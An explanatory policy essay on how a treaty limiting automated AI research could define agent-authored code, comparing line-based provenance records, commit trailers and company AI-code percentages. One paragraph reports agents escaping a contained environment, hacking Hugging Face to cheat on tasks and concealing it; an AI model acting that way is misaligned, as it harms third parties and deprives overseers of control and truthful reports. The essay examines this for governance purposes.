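# Defining agent-authored code when humans and AI agents edit together

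## Why a limit on automated research must say what counts as an agent's code

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop other AI systems. It includes proposing changes to a model's design, writing its training code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The systems that do this work are mostly AI agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and continue over many steps without a human prompt for each. If agents help build a new model that is better at this work, that model can help build an even better one. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

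During 2026, campaigners, legislators and many employees of the AI companies asked governments to limit automated research, or at least to keep track of it. Any limit has to distinguish what agents do from what people do, which is hard inside an AI laboratory because people and agents now write most of the code together. A researcher may describe an experiment in two sentences, let an agent write it, correct a few lines and run the result. A treaty against automated research might or might not forbid this work, depending on how it defines an agent's code.

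### What a restriction would limit, and why

Developers create a new model by making many small changes to the way they trained the last one. Suppose a researcher notices that the current model is weak at geometry. She guesses that the training data contain too many duplicate problems, writes a filter to remove them, trains one small model with the filter and one without, and compares their scores. If the filter helps, it goes into the code for the next full-scale training run. An agent can now take any of these steps, including the guess. A restriction on automated research would reserve some steps for humans, cap the share that agents may take, or require the laboratory to report what its agents did.

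Restricted research is research that an agreement prohibits or places under monitoring. To find a breach, an inspector would have to show that the work was restricted research and that an agent did it. An agent that repairs payroll software breaks no rule because the work isn't restricted, and a person who writes a data filter by hand breaks no rule because no agent did the work.

The case for a limit starts from speed. When people do the research, they need time to think of each improvement, write it and check it. In that time, other people can test the last model, find out what went wrong with it and perhaps pass a law. Agents shorten that time. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a declaration by civil-society groups, argues that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap.

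Another concern is losing control of the models. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes self-improving models as ones that would build their successors without relying on human adjustments. Martin argues that once models are more capable than the people who design and train them, people have by definition lost the ability to impose their will on them. The concern doesn't depend on so strong a claim, since a model might outdo its makers at research and still accept correction. But the methods for ensuring that it does are imperfect, and the sooner each model follows the last, the less time people have to find a fault before it is passed on.

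An incident in the summer of 2026 gives some support to this worry. According to Martin, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they concealed their misbehaviour. The incident is evidence about containment and only indirectly about self-improvement, because the agents were not building a successor. Still, in automated research, agents work on a laboratory's own systems, where a failure to notice what they are doing would matter a good deal.

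The heads of the companies share some of these fears. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay supporting "pacing" the frontier, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. An agreement that outsiders can verify would give them that assurance, and it would need terms that outsiders can apply.

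### Who asked for a limit in 2026

In July, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to Rep. Whitesides's office in the US House of Representatives. Its central request, quoted by Communicate Online in *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, is that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories singled out AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

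Government leaders were more general. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The text contains nothing about self-improvement or automated research, so a limit on research could at most build on its general call for control.

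The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wanted more than the leaders had called for. On 24 September its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), responded in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* by asking every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", and to license AI companies before they develop a system as well as before they release it. Four days later its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), answered the leaders' statement directly in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Brakel wants the limit to hold until research has made the practice safe, and says Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has demanded the same. Global Issues (2026) reported in *Countries must increase AI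 regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* that Türk, in an open letter published on 14 September, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and urged the countries that host frontier companies to verify what their AI can do.

AI Safety Connect, together with CeSIA and The Future Society, made the most specific request. In a statement of 24 September, they asked governments to limit RSI until it can proceed safely. They object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to start from those limits and establish a common threshold that independent parties verify. They also want an authority to which developers must demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems, including systems in internal use. Covering internal use matters particularly for research, because a laboratory can automate its research with a model that it never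 releases.

Inspectors would have to check compliance with these requests in quite different ways. To enforce Aguirre's halt on a capability, an evaluator could give a model research tasks and measure how well it does, without seeing the laboratory's code. Brakel's limit on use is harder to check. A model that can do research may be used only to write customer-service software, so the inspector has to find out what it actually did. A threshold could apply to either capability or use. If it is a share, such as the fraction of research work that agents carry out, nobody can measure it without first deciding what counts as the agents' work.

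None of the September statements contains a definition that would help with the counting, and none existed earlier in the year. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, reviewed a proposal for governing frontier AI and found that the proposal's main requirements relied on tools nobody had yet built, including metrics for recursive self-improvement.

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits automated AI research. Scher and colleagues have drafted a model agreement, but no state has adopted it, and in late September AI Safety Connect was still asking governments to open negotiations. That same week, Aguirre notes, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Talks on a different AI treaty give little reason to expect quick progress. A UN meeting on AI-powered weapons ended in November with a decision to hold more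 talks but no firm commitment (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, US Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Even if the law required only monitoring, somebody would have to decide what "autonomously" covers when a person has edited half the code.

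### Why inspectors would look at code

Brakel also asks for investment in hardware verification, which means using the chips themselves to check what a company is doing with them. Such checks might show how many chips are running, for how long, and perhaps whether the load looks like training, but they would not show who thought of the experiment. Interviews might, but they depend on candid answers from people who have something to lose.

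Code is a more promising place to look. Nearly every change to how a model learns passes through it, including the geometry filter, and laboratories already keep its history in a repository, which stores files together with a record of every saved change. Engineers use that record to undo mistakes and to find out when a fault was introduced, so a company that falsified it would hamper its own staff. Secrecy is an obstacle, since the training code is among the most valuable things a laboratory owns, but on-site inspectors could read it without taking a copy away. Brakel reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both proposed on-site inspectors in September, though for testing the safety of their systems.

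A repository records only part of the research. An agent can launch a long series of experiments by changing settings at the command line, without changing the code. But a result that the laboratory wants to keep usually ends up in the repository.

### What git records

Most software teams manage their repositories with a program called git, and an inspector would need to know only a few of its terms.

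A git diff compares two versions of the code and lists the lines removed and added. By default it works on whole lines, so if someone changes one character, the diff shows the old line as removed and a new one as added. If someone moves a function to another file, the diff shows all its lines as removed from the old file and added to the new one.

A git commit is a saved snapshot of all the files, with a message that explains what changed. Git works out the changes by comparing the snapshot with the one before. Every commit after the first also contains the identifier of at least one earlier commit. The identifier is a hash, a string of characters that git calculates from the commit's contents. Altering an old commit therefore changes its identifier and that of every commit built on it, so anyone with an earlier copy of the repository can see that something has changed.

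Each commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who put it into the repository. These are usually the same person, but they differ when, for example, a project's maintainer applies a patch (a diff saved as a file) that a volunteer sent in. Git normally takes both names from settings on the user's machine and verifies neither, so an agent running on a researcher's laptop will commit under the researcher's name unless someone has arranged otherwise. A developer can sign a commit with a cryptographic key, but the signature is evidence of who held the key and only weak evidence of who wrote the change.

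The author field is meant for one author. Teams that want to credit more people add a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message, such as Co-authored-by followed by a name. Some coding agents automatically add a trailer for themselves, but a user can turn this off or delete the trailer.

On most teams, developers work on a branch, a separate version of the history, and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared codebase. Colleagues read the diff, comment on it, and approve it or ask for changes before the merge. Many teams "squash" the branch when they merge it, which combines all its commits into one. If an agent made several commits and a person then made a correction, the main history will show a single commit with a single author field and won't show the order of their changes.

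Pull requests and reviews are features of hosting platforms such as GitHub, and git does not store them. An inspector who receives only a copy of the repository will usually get the history of the code without the record of who approved it.

### Four mixed cases

A file is easy to classify if a person typed all of it, or if an agent planned, wrote and merged it without human involvement. The definition is needed for the cases in between, and four versions of the geometry filter cover most of them.

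In the first case, the researcher writes the filter with autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines as she types and inserts them only if she accepts. She accepts many suggestions, so much of the text comes from a model, but the model never continues by itself, and each piece is in front of her when it goes in. Autocomplete is not an agent in the sense used above, so a rule about agents would not cover this code, though a rule about "AI-generated code" would. Git lists her as the author and does not record the suggestions.

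In the edited draft, an agent writes the whole patch and the researcher then edits it. She renames some variables, deletes a function she does not need, and corrects a setting that would have thrown out good problems along with the duplicates. Her corrections may change very little of the text and still determine whether the filter works. If she commits only at the end, the repository has no draft to compare with the finished version.

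When an agent writes the filter and opens a pull request, a colleague can approve it without typing any code. The colleague may have spent an hour on the diff, run the code and thought hard about how the filter would affect the model, or may have only glanced at the diff. The platform's record of the approval can look the same either way.

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour. Here people wrote the filter long ago, and an agent splits the file that contains it into several shorter ones. The filter still removes the same problems. Git's blame command finds the last commit to change each line, and unless the user tells it to search for text that has moved, it will now show the agent's commit for lines that a person worked out. Using blame to decide authorship would therefore credit the agent with the idea behind the filter, when it only reorganised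 the code.

### The attribution unit

These cases are awkward because a rule can assign authorship of a line, a commit or a decision. Whichever it uses is its attribution unit, and the choice can greatly change a count. Suppose that in one day a researcher makes one commit of ten lines that change how a model learns, and an agent makes one commit of 990 lines of routine tests that she asked for. By line, the agent did 99 per cent of the day's work. By commit, it did half. If the rule counts only decisions about what to work on, and the researcher made both, the agent did none.

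Drafters have four options. They can classify code line by line, so that any text an agent produced is an agent's code, wherever it sits in a file. They can classify whole commits or pull requests, the units in which developers already save and review their work, and which already carry names. They can classify code by who chose the task and the approach and who judged the result good enough, regardless of who typed it. Or they can restrict the research itself, with no test of authorship, so that a laboratory may not run a forbidden experiment even if a person wrote all the code.

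## Attribution by line of code

Under a line-based definition, a line is agent-authored if an agent wrote it and no person has since rewritten it. This does not depend on who asked for the line, who read it or whose name is on the commit.

The main advantage of this rule is that the origin of a line is a matter of fact. When a line enters a file, either a person typed it or a program inserted it, and the program can log the event. Nobody has to judge how hard the researcher thought about the problem or whether her colleague really read the diff. The edited draft of the geometry filter is hard to classify if the whole patch must have one author, but it is easier to classify line by line. The agent wrote most of it, the researcher wrote the parts she corrected, and a good record shows which are which.

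An inspector could also total the agent-written lines for a file, a team or a year, and a treaty could set its limit in the same terms. For instance, it could allow agents to write no more than a fifth of the new lines in a laboratory's training code. The drafters could use an existing measure, since software companies already track how much of their code AI writes, partly to learn whether the tools are worth what they cost, and some publish the result.

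### Recording who wrote a line

Git can't supply this information by itself, because its snapshots don't show how the files were changed. The laboratory needs a provenance record, which is data showing which person, tool or session produced the code. A tool saves this data as people and agents write the code.

*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, defines a format for such records. Each record lists the files that changed, the model conversations that contributed to each file, and the ranges of lines that came from each conversation. One example attributes lines 42 to 67 of parser.ts to a Claude model and links to the conversation, so that a reader can go from the lines to the request behind them.

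Each range can carry one of four labels. "Human" means that a developer wrote the code directly, and "AI" means that a model generated it. "Mixed" covers AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. "Unknown" is for code whose origin nobody can determine. The mixed label doesn't show how much was edited. It applies both to a line in which the researcher corrected one digit and to a line that she rewrote almost entirely, so a treaty would have to specify whose lines these are. The AI label covers both agents and autocomplete, which a rule about agents needs to distinguish.

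Line numbers go out of date as soon as someone inserts a line higher up in the file, so Cursor ties the numbers to a particular commit. To find who wrote line 50 of today's file, a user runs git blame to get the last commit that changed the line, then looks up the record for that commit and file and finds the range that contains the line. A range can also include a content hash, a short string that the tool calculates from the text of the lines. If the same text appears later in another file, it has the same hash, so the user can still match it to the record.

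The draft requires a record to have only a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files with line ranges. The commit, the model and even the contributor label are optional. Cursor also lets each tool decide where to store the records and what to do with them when someone merges or rewrites commits. This flexibility is reasonable for version 0.1.0 of a voluntary standard, but a treaty would have to specify all these points.

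Git AI, an open-source extension to git, records edits itself. It connects to the coding agents on a developer's machine through hooks, which are points where an agent's software runs an outside program. Each time the agent edits a file, writes a new one or runs a terminal command, the hook triggers a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a diff between the current files and those at the previous checkpoint, labeled AI or human. If the researcher edits the files herself between two runs of the agent, her changes go into a checkpoint labeled human.

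When the developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into one log and attaches it to the commit as a git note, which is text that git stores alongside a commit without altering it. For each file, the note lists the agent sessions that wrote it and the lines each one wrote. It also gives the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full session. In one of Git AI's examples, a first session wrote lines 1 to 8 and 10 to 21 of a file, and a second session wrote line 9 and lines 22 to 30. The second session may have replaced one of the first session's lines and then added more at the end.

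Git attaches each note to a commit's hash. When a team squashes a branch or otherwise rewrites its history, the new commits have new hashes, and the notes stay attached to the old ones. Git AI rewrites the notes to match, typically within a tenth of a second. Even after a squash, the note lists an agent's lines separately from a person's corrections. The developers list some known gaps, including git's own command for moving a file.

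Git AI relies on agents to mark what they write. It doesn't try to recognise AI text by its style, which its developers call an "anti-pattern". This avoids false guesses but covers only agents that have a hook. If the researcher copies a function from a chatbot in her browser, Git AI will presumably record it in a human checkpoint. It may also record autocomplete suggestions that she accepts there, which would suit a rule that applies only to agents.

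Git AI's website now has a notice saying that the project is part of OpenAI. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), an item in a news digest of 13 September, reports that OpenAI hired the founders to help demonstrate the return on investment from Codex, its coding agent. So one of the companies that a treaty would restrict now owns a tool that inspectors might want to use. But the code is open, so an inspectorate could maintain its own version.

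### From lines to percentages

Google has published a simple formula for the share of code that AI writes, using characters instead of lines:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that AI helped to complete 50 per cent of code characters at the company, meaning that engineers accepted as many characters from autocomplete as they typed. The calculation excluded pasted text.

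The AI's share is much higher when pasted text is left out. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the share for four weeks of March 2025 in two ways. It was 70.6 per cent without pastes, and 28.7 per cent when the denominator included pastes of under 1,000 characters, except pastes of whole files. These figures imply that for every 100 characters the engineers accepted from the AI, they typed about 42 and pasted about 207. The figures don't show who first wrote the pasted text, which could have come from the engineer, a colleague or a chatbot.

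Both versions count characters when they are accepted, whether or not they stay in the code. According to Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written*, the code editor Windsurf instead measures at each commit and calculates 100 × W ÷ (W + D). W is the number of new bytes that came from accepted AI results and are still in the code, and D is the number of new bytes that the developer typed. (In most code, a byte is one character.) If the agent writes a long function and the developer deletes it before committing, the function adds nothing to W. If the developer corrects a word in one of the agent's lines, the bytes of that word count toward D and the rest of the line still counts toward W. Large pastes and moved files count toward neither.

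Until June 2025, W counted only autocomplete suggestions, not code written by Windsurf's agent, Cascade. Most customers saw a figure of 30 to 50 per cent. On 12 June the company added Cascade's edits, and the figures rose sharply overnight, though customers were presumably working much as before. Cognition tells customers to expect at least 85 per cent and often more than 95. In the company's own use, the share is 95 per cent in the Windsurf editor, which has the agent, and 41 per cent in plugins that have only the older features.

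The last comparison shows that a tool can tell an agent's edits from autocomplete if its makers design it to, which is encouraging for a treaty about agents. But the formulas also show that a cap of, say, 50 per cent has no meaning until the treaty defines the denominator and sets the time of measurement. Google's engineers would have been well under or well over such a cap in March 2025, depending on how the drafters treated pasted text.

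### What the companies' percentages include

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the best-defined public figure. As of May 2026, the company's model, Claude, had authored more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before the release of its coding agent in February 2025. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but those estimates included scripts and experimental code.

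People did not write all of the code outside the 80 per cent. Anthropic notes that some of it is the automatic output of ordinary programs, and that its attribution system has gaps, so some may be Claude's. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, a code generator produced 10 and people wrote 8. Claude's share would be 82 per cent of all the code, but 91 per cent of the code written by either Claude or a person. The real split could be quite different, and a treaty would have to say which of the two shares it limits.

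Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing by Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Part of the rise since May could come from a change of unit, because a contribution might be a line, a commit or a pull request. The figure also doesn't measure the share of research and development that Claude leads, which Anthropic puts much lower.

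Google's figure is harder to interpret. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports the claim by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and gives earlier values of 25 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in autumn 2025. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) has a fuller version, in which the new code is AI-generated "and approved by engineers". The extra words describe what happens to the code afterwards, but don't clarify whether new code includes tests, pasted text and generated files.

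The choice of denominator could make a large difference to Google's figures. Google researchers Chandra and Tabachnyk reported 50 per cent in the same year for which Pichai's figure was 25. For 2025, Kanchwala gives a figure of around 30 per cent, close to the 28.7 per cent that Tabachnyk and colleagues obtained by including pasted text in the denominator. Pichai was probably using something like this broader denominator at the time. It is unclear whether the 75 per cent figure uses it too, especially as engineers now supervise agents that write whole changes.

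In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using public statements and private discussions with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote more like 50 per cent of merged lines on average. The share would probably be closer to 90 per cent if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once.

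Greenblatt had to write a definition to judge the prediction, and it would be a reasonable starting point for a treaty drafter. It covers code for the kind of work that the company's employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done, as measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories. It excludes code that models generate during their own training, synthetic data (material that a model produces for training) and, probably, one-off code that nobody merges. It includes code that people would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing experiment results, as long as it is the kind of thing people do write.

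However, leaving out one-off code is a serious flaw in a restriction on research. The researcher may test the geometry filter with a script that she never merges, and merge the filter itself only if the test succeeds. Counting merged lines is easier than counting all useful code, but it misses many of the experiments, especially failed ones.

Greenblatt also doubts that the share is a good measure of speed. If people kept writing as much code as before and agents added nine times that amount, the agents' share would be 90 per cent and total output would be ten times as high. But Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive at a 90 per cent share, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. One reader objected that this would require the quality of committed code to fall a long way, and expected at least a fourfold gain.

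Newer data from Anthropic are consistent with both views. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. For a treaty that aims to slow research, the gain in speed is what matters, and the share of lines written by AI is only a rough indicator of it. Greenblatt grants that the share of merged lines has some predictive value and is easier to measure than the speed-up.

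### Edited, moved, deleted and generated lines

Percentages also depend on how the rule treats a line that both an agent and a person have edited. The maker of Windsurf had a stricter rule when it was called Codeium than it has now. Codeium's *The Art of Analytics* gives the example of a developer who accepts a five-line suggestion and changes or deletes three of the lines before committing. Codeium credited the AI with only the two unchanged lines.

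The rules can give very different results for the edited draft of the geometry filter. Suppose the agent's draft has 100 lines of 40 characters each. The researcher deletes a 30-line function. She replaces a five-letter variable name with another five-letter name on 20 of the remaining lines, and on one more line she corrects the two digits of the setting that would have thrown out good problems. She has typed 102 characters and changed 21 of the 70 remaining lines. The table shows the share of the work that each rule would credit to the agent.

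| What the rule counts | Who uses it | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Characters at the moment of acceptance | Chandra and Tabachnyk | 97.5% (4,000 of 4,102) |
| Bytes that survive until the commit | Cognition | 96.4% (2,698 of 2,800) |
| Lines that nobody has changed | Codeium | 70% (49 of 70) |
| Lines by contributor label | Cursor | 70% AI and 30% mixed |
| Last commit to change each line, if the agent committed its draft first | git blame | 70% (49 of 70) |
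| Last commit to change each line, if the researcher made the only commit, under her own name | git blame | 0% |

All of these results except the last are defensible, and a treaty could adopt one of them and apply it consistently. But under every rule, the two corrected digits count for almost nothing or for one line in 70, even though the filter would have damaged the training data without them.

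Cognition concedes that the percentage of code written by AI can mean little. AI is more likely to produce boilerplate, the routine code that surrounds the important part, and the few per cent that developers type are more likely to be core logic, which takes a disproportionate time to write. Boilerplate is commonly ten or a hundred times as long as the logic it surrounds, so a researcher who worked out and typed all the core logic herself would be the author of between 1 and 9 per cent of the code. Cognition's concession deserves some weight because the company sells the tool and benefits from a high percentage.

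Moved code causes a different kind of error. The lookup in Agent Trace begins with git blame, which traces the refactored filter to the agent's commit. If the record for that commit attributes the new files to the agent, the human lines are labeled as AI-written. Blame's options for finding moved text match passages above a minimum length, so they can miss short lines and lines that the agent altered while moving them. Content hashes are stricter, because changing one character anywhere in the range gives a different hash. They also help only if a tool recorded the original lines, and most old human code was written before these tools existed.

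Formatting programs can also change attribution on a small scale. They rearrange spacing and line breaks automatically, so one long line written by a person can become three lines attributed to an agent's commit. Blame has an option to ignore spacing changes within a line, but tracing a line to its original author is harder once it has been split.

Deleted lines are hard to attribute because they are no longer in the file. Cursor counts deletions as contributions, along with additions and modifications, but it records contributions as ranges of lines in the saved version of a file, where a deleted line has no position. Cognition admits that the value of a change often comes from removing old code and that it has no great way of capturing this. In a sample Git AI log covering about five minutes of work, the developer adds one line and removes four, while agents add more than 180.

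An experiment in AI research can consist entirely of deleting code. Researchers often remove one component of a training method to see whether the model gets worse, a technique called ablation. An agent might run fifty ablations and recommend that the laboratory permanently drop three components, and the finished code would contain no line by the agent. A treaty could count the removed lines in each diff as well as the added ones, which git makes easy. But this would overstate other work, because an agent that deletes a folder of obsolete files may remove more lines in a minute than a research team writes in a month.

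Generated files are text that an ordinary program produces from a short description, such as a list of every outside package that a project needs. They can be very long, and nobody writes or reads them line by line. Cursor says that if an agent creates a script and the script writes code, the code should still count as the agent's. Otherwise, an agent could write everything through scripts and none of it would count. But under this rule, an agent that writes a 20-line script may receive credit for 5,000 lines of settings. If a person then runs the same script again, it is unclear under the draft who gets credit. The simplest remedy is to exclude generated files by name, though someone must keep the list accurate. A definition also needs to specify whether documentation counts as code, since agents write a lot of it and Windsurf doesn't separate the two.

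Most of these faults have a technical remedy, or at least a convention that drafters could adopt. But if the count were adjusted for the unequal importance of lines, it would no longer be the simple record of fact that made this definition attractive. To give the corrected setting its proper weight, an inspector would have to understand what the line does to the model.

### The comparison with copyright

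US copyright law also has to separate human from machine contributions within a single work, because it protects only the expression (the particular words, images or code) that a human created. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of an AI system's output, given the technology generally available at the time. A person can still claim copyright in her own material where it remains perceptible in the output, and in her creative changes and arrangement. The Office decides case by case and sets no percentage.

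In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The applicant had named an AI system as the sole author of an image, so the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to a work made partly by AI.

By this test, the researcher would not become the author of the agent's filter by asking for it in two sentences. If she rewrote a passage, she might have a claim to that passage, but the two corrected digits are probably too slight to be creative. A colleague who only approved the pull request would have created no expression. These results agree fairly well with a count of lines, but the two methods differ when the agent splits up the old file, because human expression remains human after it is moved. That is a better answer than git blame gives, but a lawyer reaches it by comparing the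 texts and judging what is original in them, which no tool does automatically. Cursor expressly excludes ownership and copyright from what Agent Trace tracks.

Copyright also deliberately excludes ideas, procedures and methods so that other people can use them. The guess that duplicate problems were holding the model back is an idea, and the way of removing them is a method. A restriction on automated research is largely about such ideas and methods, because two filters that share no code could improve the next model equally. If agents chose every experiment and people wrote the code to run it, the laboratory would have no agent-authored code under either test.

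## Attribution by commit or pull request

A treaty could instead give one label to each change, either a commit or a whole pull request. Developers already work in these units, and if a commit causes a problem, they can revert it, undoing the whole change with a new commit. The two digits that the researcher corrected in the geometry filter make sense only with the code around them, and developers add the filter to the training code or remove it as a whole.

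The label is also easy to maintain, because it takes one line in the commit message and nobody has to update it when the file changes later. In *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code*, Tanna, a software engineer, describes putting comments beside functions that came from a model. Keeping these comments correct became cumbersome as the code changed, so Tanna now adds a trailer to each commit. Tanna prefers commits to pull requests because a project loses whatever its pull requests recorded when it leaves its hosting platform, as the programming language Zig is leaving GitHub.

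Commit labels work in some cases where counting lines fails. When an agent removes a component for an ablation, it leaves no lines of its own in the finished file, but the commit that removed the component can still carry a label. If an agent splits up a file containing an old filter that people wrote, the label goes on the commit that splits the file, and the filter's original commit keeps its human author.

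Finally, a person can be held responsible for a commit's label. The Apache Software Foundation's *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, an unofficial draft for the open-source projects Apache supports, treats a commit message as the committer's own statement, even if AI helped write the code. If a treaty made false labels an offence, inspectors would know whom to question.

The drafters would still have to decide when a change needs the label. They could require it for any AI involvement or only for substantial involvement, or they could name the responsible human as the author regardless of how much the agent wrote. Software projects have tried all three approaches.

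### Trailers in use

GitHub introduced the Co-authored-by trailer for human colleagues, and hosting sites display every name it lists. Another unofficial Apache draft, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, discusses its use for AI. A project may list Claude as a co-author to record where the code came from, without claiming that Claude is legally an author. The draft also mentions a proposed ai-assisted-by trailer, which would avoid the ambiguity.

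Apache's draft on commit messages recommends a Generated-by trailer, which names the tool that produced the code, and a second trailer, Apache-ai, if the AI played a significant role. In one sample message, the Apache-ai trailer is used to record that the AI drafted a function's signature and connection logic, while a person wrote the error handling and integration. But the sample for a commit in which a person heavily edited an AI's draft has neither trailer. It describes the work in ordinary sentences, so a search of the history for Generated-by would miss the commit.

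The Assisted-by trailer makes a weaker claim, that AI helped in some way. Linux kernel developers asked for it during much of 2026. They also use Signed-off-by, a trailer in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding Signed-off-by because only humans can legally certify this.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI help but does not let them list an AI as co-author or add an assisted-by trailer, according to a message on the kernel's mailing list that quotes the news site LWN.net. If every contributor followed this policy, a count of AI trailers would be zero.

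### Labelling any AI involvement

The lowest threshold is to label any change that AI had a part in. Contributors only have to know whether they used AI, and nobody has to judge how much is too much. A complete ban needs this threshold. In April 2024, for example, the council of Gentoo, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux, banned contributions made with the help of natural-language AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics.

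It is unclear how common such bans are. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) claims that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed AI contributions, but names none. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research on project policies and concludes that the policies generally permit AI help if contributors disclose it and a human remains accountable.

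This threshold is a problem because AI now has some part in almost everything. In July 2026, Burkov (2026), a kernel developer, asked the mailing list which of seven uses of AI required the Assisted-by tag. They ranged from having a model write the whole patch in one go to learning something from the AI summary above a Google search. Burkov tagged a patch only if a model had written it. He thought that if developers also had to tag patches for which a model had explored designs, found a bug or reviewed the result, nearly every patch would need the tag and it would mean nothing. Posch reports that kernel developers now run several AI models on each patch to review it, so even a patch written entirely by hand would meet the threshold.

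All four versions of the geometry filter would carry the label too, including the one the researcher typed with autocomplete. A limit on labelled commits would then be close to a limit on all commits. The low threshold would work better for a small area of research where a treaty banned all use of AI, because any involvement would be a breach.

The kernel developers also had trouble getting people to use their tag. An earlier version of their guidance asked for the agent's name and the model's version. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that this was meant to help developers find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to some kind of security flaw. In July the developers moved to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", partly because the full version gave AI companies free advertising.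 Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags at the time before accepting patches.

On 8 October the kernel's senior developers met in Prague and agreed that the tag no longer served its purpose and should be dropped. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use* (2026) reports LWN's count for the Linux 7.3 development cycle, in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes, about 10 per cent, carried the tag. One maintainer at the meeting guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors use language models. These figures measure different things, since a contributor who uses AI for debugging may write every patch by hand. But some contributors left out the tag because they had never read the rule or feared hostility towards AI users, and few maintainers asked about it.

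An AI laboratory could label agent commits more reliably, because it employs its developers and controls their tools. It could configure its agents to add the trailer automatically. But if labels counted towards a legal limit, the laboratory would have a stronger motive than any volunteer to omit them, and inspectors would need a way to find unlabelled agent commits.

At the Prague meeting, one developer half-jokingly proposed a Not-assisted-by tag instead. The idea suits a laboratory where agents write most of the code, because there are fewer human commits to label. Anthropic reported in May that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of its merged code. A treaty could treat every unlabelled commit as an agent's. Forgetting a label would then raise the count of agent commits instead of lowering it, and a laboratory that wanted to hide an agent's work would have to falsely label it as not assisted.

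### Labelling substantial involvement

A higher threshold would make the label more informative. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still has one. It applies when a tool, rather than a person who signed off, created a "meaningful amount" of the content. It exempts spelling corrections, reformatting, mechanical changes such as renaming variables, and typing aids that complete names or common boilerplate. It covers a function that a chatbot wrote, and a file that a coding assistant generated and a person then cleaned up by hand.

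By this standard the edited draft of the geometry filter needs disclosure, and so does the agent's pull request that a colleague only approved. Autocomplete is exempt if it finishes short, predictable pieces of code, though some tools suggest whole functions. The refactoring is hard to classify because splitting a file is mechanical in one sense, but the agent has to decide which functions belong together.

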